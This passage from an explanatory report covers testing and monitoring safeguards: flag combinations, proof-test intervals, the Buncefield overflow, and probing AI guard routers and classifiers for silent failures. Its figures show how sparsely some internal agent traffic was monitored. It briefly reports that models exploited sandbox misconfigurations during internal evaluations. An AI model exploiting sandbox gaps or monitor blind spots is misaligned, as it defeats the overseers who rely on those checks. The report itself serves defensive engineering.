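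The flight guidance project divided the work similarly but used a different kind of hazard analysis. Tribble, Miller and Lempia first identified the safety properties the system needed, then formally verified them in the model (*Software Safety Analysis of a Flight Guidance System*).

### Testing combinations of flags

Safeguard-switching software often has many configuration flags. Twenty on-off flags have 1,048,576 possible combinations. Testing them all at one second each would take about 12 days, and with thirty flags it would take 34 years.

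Pairwise testing needs far fewer tests. It covers all four combinations of every pair of flags, but not every combination of the whole set. Three flags need only four tests instead of eight:

| Test | Internal user | Streaming | Retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

For twenty flags, eight well-chosen tests are enough to cover every pair of settings, because each test covers 190 pairs at once. But if a safeguard switches off only when all three flags in the table are on, none of the four tests there will reveal it. Testers can instead cover every group of three flags, but this takes more tests and may still miss a fault that needs four.

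Pairwise testing also ignores the order in which people change settings, and that order was crucial on the Therac-25. Each test has to check that the safeguards work. A test of Anthropic's internal-use flag would have exposed the missing records only if the tester had sent a request that should set off the classifier and then looked for it in the log.

If engineers can model the flag logic, they can check every combination of flags. A million combinations is a small number for model checking, which has handled a part of the cockpit display software with about 10³⁷ reachable states. Pairwise tests are still useful on the real software because it may contain connections between flags that the model leaves out.

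### What a proof cannot show about a classifier

In a guard router, a proof can cover what happens after the classifier runs. Engineers can treat the classifier's result as an input that may be "flagged", "not flagged" or missing because the classifier has crashed. They can then prove that the restricted model never answers a request whose result is "flagged" or missing, under any combination of retries, settings and model changes. This would catch errors such as a retry path that skips the check.

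The proof does not show that the classifier flags harmful requests. If the classifier lets through a request for help with a weapon, the router can follow its rules perfectly and still send the request to the restricted model. Proving that the classifier catches such requests would require a formal definition of a harmful request, and no one has a definition that covers everything people might write. Zheng and colleagues conclude that applying formal verification directly to large AI models raises severe problems of scale and specification. They recommend concentrating proofs on parts whose correct behavior people can define, and caution that a model's strong benchmark results do not show that the whole system is safe.

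No router can tell a defender from an attacker who sends exactly the same request if the text is its only input. In that case, δ in Wan and colleagues' formula is 0, and a router that gives 95% of defenders a full answer also gives one to 95% of attackers. Identity checks and account history can raise δ, but developers have to measure by how much. The router can also choose a response that is acceptable for both people, which is a reason to send such requests to a less capable model.

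## Finding a failed switch in service

A switch proven correct before launch can still fail in service if a relay corrodes or someone changes a setting. People usually notice when a controller that runs all the time breaks. But a switch that turns on an emergency trip may not be needed for years, so it can stay broken for months without anyone noticing. Unless someone tests the switch or checks its records, an accident may be the first sign of this latent failure.

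### How the test interval affects the risk

Suppose a switch fails at random at a constant rate λ, and a complete test every *T* hours finds and repairs any failure. The chance that the switch is already dead *t* hours after a test is

1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λ*t*

as long as λ*t* is small. This chance rises in a nearly straight line from zero just after one test to λ*T* just before the next. An emergency can come at any point in between, so the average probability of failure on demand is half the final value:

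λ*T*/2

With a failure rate of λ = 0.00001 per hour, or one failure in about 11 years, a switch tested yearly would have an average probability of about 0.044 of being in a failed state, so it would not work in about 1 of every 23 emergencies. Weekly tests reduce that probability to about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,200.

Changing only the test interval can change a safeguard's safety integrity level. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, give an example in which the average probability of failure on demand is 0.007 with yearly tests and 0.014 with tests every two years. The longer interval drops the safeguard from level 2 to level 1.

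The formula assumes that failures are random and that the test is complete. A configuration error breaks both assumptions. Somebody causes it by installing the wrong setting, possibly on every copy of the switch at once, so a failure rate based on worn parts does not predict it. A routine test may also miss the error. For example, a test that never repeats a request will not find an error that affects only repeated requests. Engineers therefore need to test after every change as well as on a schedule.

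### Tests that miss part of the safeguard

Industrial engineers call these checks proof tests. A complete one runs from the sensor to the final action. According to Green and Bell, the tester simulates the dangerous condition at the input, watches the output device respond, and checks every voting arrangement and what happens when a signal or power supply is lost. The procedure must also state how fast the safeguard should respond. The tester records the equipment's condition as found, including whether it would have worked in an emergency.

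Many tests cover less. Guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, notes that testing some components would destroy them, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions. Plants cannot test others in the usual way while the process is running. If a test finds a fraction *c* of failures every *T*₁ hours, and a complete test finds the rest every *T*₂ hours, the average becomes

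*c*λ*T*₁/2 + (1 − *c*)λ*T*₂/2

For the switch with λ = 0.00001 per hour:

| Tests | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| Complete test every week | 0.0008 |
| Weekly test that finds 90% of failures, complete test every year | 0.005 |
| Complete test every year | 0.044 |
| Weekly test that finds 90% of failures, complete test every ten years | 0.045 |

More than 500 partial tests over ten years, with one complete test at the end, are no better than ten complete ones.

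Testing can also reduce protection. If each weekly test takes the safeguard out of service for an hour, it is off for another 0.6% of the time, which adds 0.006 to the average. With an hour of downtime per test, the average is lowest, at about 0.0045, when tests are about 19 days apart.

Someone may also forget to turn the safeguard back on after a test. Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests* lists returning the system to service as a step that a test procedure has to cover. If 1 test in 100 leaves the safeguard off until the next test, the safeguard is off for an extra 1% of the time. More frequent testing does not reduce that share, because every test is another chance to make the mistake.

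### Buncefield

In December 2005, a high-level switch at the Buncefield oil depot in England failed to stop a tank from overflowing because its test lever was not locked in the working position. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major industrial hazards, describes the failure.

Petrol was flowing into Tank 912 on the night of December 10. At 3:05 a.m. the level gauge stuck, and its three alarms could not sound because they all relied on its reading. The separate high-level switch should have sounded another alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it did nothing. Petrol began to spill from the roof at about 5:37. More than 250,000 liters had escaped by the time the vapor exploded, just after 6 a.m. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

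The switch had a lever for testing it:

| Lever position | Effect |
|---|---|
| Raised | Activates the alarm circuit, as a full tank would |
| Horizontal | Normal operation |
| Lowered | Disables the switch |

The lowered position was useful only where the switch had to detect a low level, which Tank 912 did not need. A padlock should have held the lever horizontal. Staff at the company that installed and maintained the switch apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, so they did not fit it. After the periodic tests, they left the lever lowered or free to fall.

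HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010) warns that a switch of this type can appear to work when tested but be inoperative in normal use. Checking after each test that the lever was horizontal and locked would have caught a lever left in the wrong position. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal, which is better because it doesn't rely on someone remembering to check.

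Unlike the switch, the gauge had given plenty of warning. It had stuck intermittently since August, but neither the site's managers nor the maintenance company responded effectively. The site's audits checked whether safety systems were in place but not whether they worked.

### Probing a guard router

A guard router can also fail silently, because a user whose request skips the checks still gets an ordinary answer. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) examine gateways, which pass requests to models from several companies. They find that the most severe failures return the normal success code and pass every standard health check. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) reports one program that turned off the safety filters on Google's Gemini without logging the change. Another sent requests to a different provider after an error and still reported success.

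Operators can look for a failed switch with probes, harmless requests that the service should block. A probe might contain a meaningless phrase that the operator has set the classifier to treat as forbidden. If the model answers, the safeguard is not working on that request. The safeguard can stay in service during probing, so a program can send a probe every few minutes.

*Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) uses similar markers to compare software before and after a repair. Each test checks whether the monitor detects the marker and, if the monitor is supposed to act, whether it acts. In NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safeguards to language-model applications, a detector correctly reported forbidden text and would have passed a test of detection alone, but the software let the text through because nothing connected the detector's result to the decision to block.

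Liao confirmed 18 failures in 11 groups of projects. They were chosen partly because they were easy to reproduce, so they do not show how common such failures are, but they do show where to put probes:

| Fault | Where to put the marker |
|---|---|
| The monitor looks in the wrong part of a request | Only in the part it may be missing, such as a nested tool call |
| A detection does not lead to a block | Anywhere the detector is sure to find it |
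| Two fields disagree and the monitor reads the wrong one | Only in the field that should take priority |
| The software adds a new kind of input after the check | Only in that input, such as an image |

A marker tests the connections between the router's parts, but not the classifier's judgment. To test that, operators also need to send known harmful requests from a private test set and compare the detection rate with the rate at launch.

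### Why random probes need a list of routes

Suppose 1% of requests escape the checks. The chance that at least one of 300 randomly chosen probes escapes too is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If only 0.1% of requests escape, reaching the same confidence takes about 3,000 probes. In both cases, the probes have to be a random sample of all the ways that requests reach the model. Probes that all use the customer route can't find a fault on another route, however many are sent, so they could not have found Anthropic's eleven-month gap, which affected contractors.

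An inventory of routes solves much of this problem. It lists every way to reach the model, such as the app, the API, each cloud partner, contractor platforms, internal agents and test environments, and the safeguards that should be active on each. Retries and tool results need their own entries if the software builds those requests separately. If one of ten routes carries 1% of the traffic and has no checks, one probe per route, ten in total, will find it. If the checks on that route fail a tenth of the time, finding the fault with 95% confidence takes about 30 probes per route.

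People can forget to list a route, so the inventory also needs checking. Every request has to reach a server that runs the model, whatever route it takes, so comparing those servers' counts with the classifiers' records can reveal an unlisted route. If the servers answered 1,000,000 requests in a day and the classifiers recorded only 990,000 decisions, 10,000 answers had no recorded check. Servers can also refuse any request without the label of a listed route.

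Operators can make a table of which types of failure have an alert, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) suggests. The paper describes a pattern from several companies in which a model's answers became longer and slowed the service. No alert covered answer length, so the team found out three weeks later from a backlog of support tickets.

### Records that survive when the safeguard is off

Anthropic's gap stayed hidden because one setting turned off both the classifiers and their log. A separate component should therefore keep the log, and the setting that turns off a safeguard should not be able to affect that log. For each request, the model server could record the route, the checks that ran, their results and the model that answered. It would also record any check skipped because of a setting.

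The record should also include the reason for each switch. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant that logs what triggered every fallback. It separates technical failures, such as timeouts, from policy failures, such as having no permitted action, because different teams have to fix them.

Outsiders can keep their own records if the service reports which model answered. *Permission Denied* (2026) recorded the model that served each request when testing coding agents. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, at least one answer came from a fallback model in 27.6% of 801 trials with Claude Fable 5, compared with the 20.9% Anthropic had reported for the same benchmark. The testers needed their own record to find this difference. It may come from a different setup or a later version of the classifiers, so it does not prove that either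 figure is wrong.

A second detection method can also reveal what the main one misses. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it answers. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had classified as potentially harmful, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Since June 2026, it has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. It can also reveal that a classifier has stopped working, provided that the same setting does not turn off both.

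### When activations suddenly fall

A sudden fall in activations should trigger an alarm, because the number of dangerous requests seldom drops to zero overnight. Each route needs its own alarm. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day and flags 1% of them. If a route with 1,000 of those requests loses its classifier, the total falls from about 1,000 flags to 990. Ordinary variation is about 30 flags in either direction, so nobody would notice the drop. On that route, flags fall from about ten a day to none, which would happen by chance only about once in 23,000 days.

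Activation rates are less useful for rare events. If a route normally produces one flag every ten days, a month without flags is not unusual, and probes will find a fault much sooner. An alarm for falling rates also misses a safeguard that never worked, because its rate was zero from the start. New routes therefore need a minimum expected rate based on similar traffic, or a successful probe before they open.

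The detection rate can also fall after a deliberate change, such as Anthropic's August 2026 update to its biology classifier. Resending the harmful test requests after such a change shows whether the rate has fallen.

Rising activation rates matter as well. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), frequent activations of a robot's safety filter can mean that its safety margins are shrinking, even if no single event counts as a failure. The paper also notes that monitors can fail, for example through incomplete coverage or too many alerts.

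*Springdrift* (2026), a system for running AI agents, checks each request with safety probes. If the model returns an error during a probe, the system treats the result as inconclusive and lets the request through. It alerts the operator only after three such errors in a row, which avoids an alarm for every brief glitch and still detects a complete outage within three requests. But if probes fail at random 10% of the time, three consecutive failures take about 1,100 requests on average, and about 110 of those requests go without a working probe. Counting failures over the last 100 requests would catch this sooner.

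### How much AI companies monitor

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer's framework required the company to test its safeguards only when drafting a safeguards report. The paper recommended continuous monitoring, because a safeguard that passed its test can stop working before the next report.

According to ai.rud.is's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, how much of its own staff's AI use Anthropic monitored depended heavily on the type of traffic. One monitor covered all responses with extended reasoning from common agent software. Another covered 25% of potentially impactful actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal API traffic that showed signs of tool use. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, if the monitor samples requests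 independently, it has about an 18% chance of sampling any part of a 100-request agent run.

By the end of August, Anthropic had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It also searched the records of recent internal evaluations and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to outside systems being compromised.

Safeguards on training data can also fail silently. thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of filters meant to keep certain transcripts of AI misbehavior out of its training data. The filters were misconfigured for several generations of models, and nobody noticed until staff investigated a recent model's behavior. Anthropic could test such a filter before each training run by adding a few of the forbidden transcripts to a copy of the data and checking that the filter removes them.
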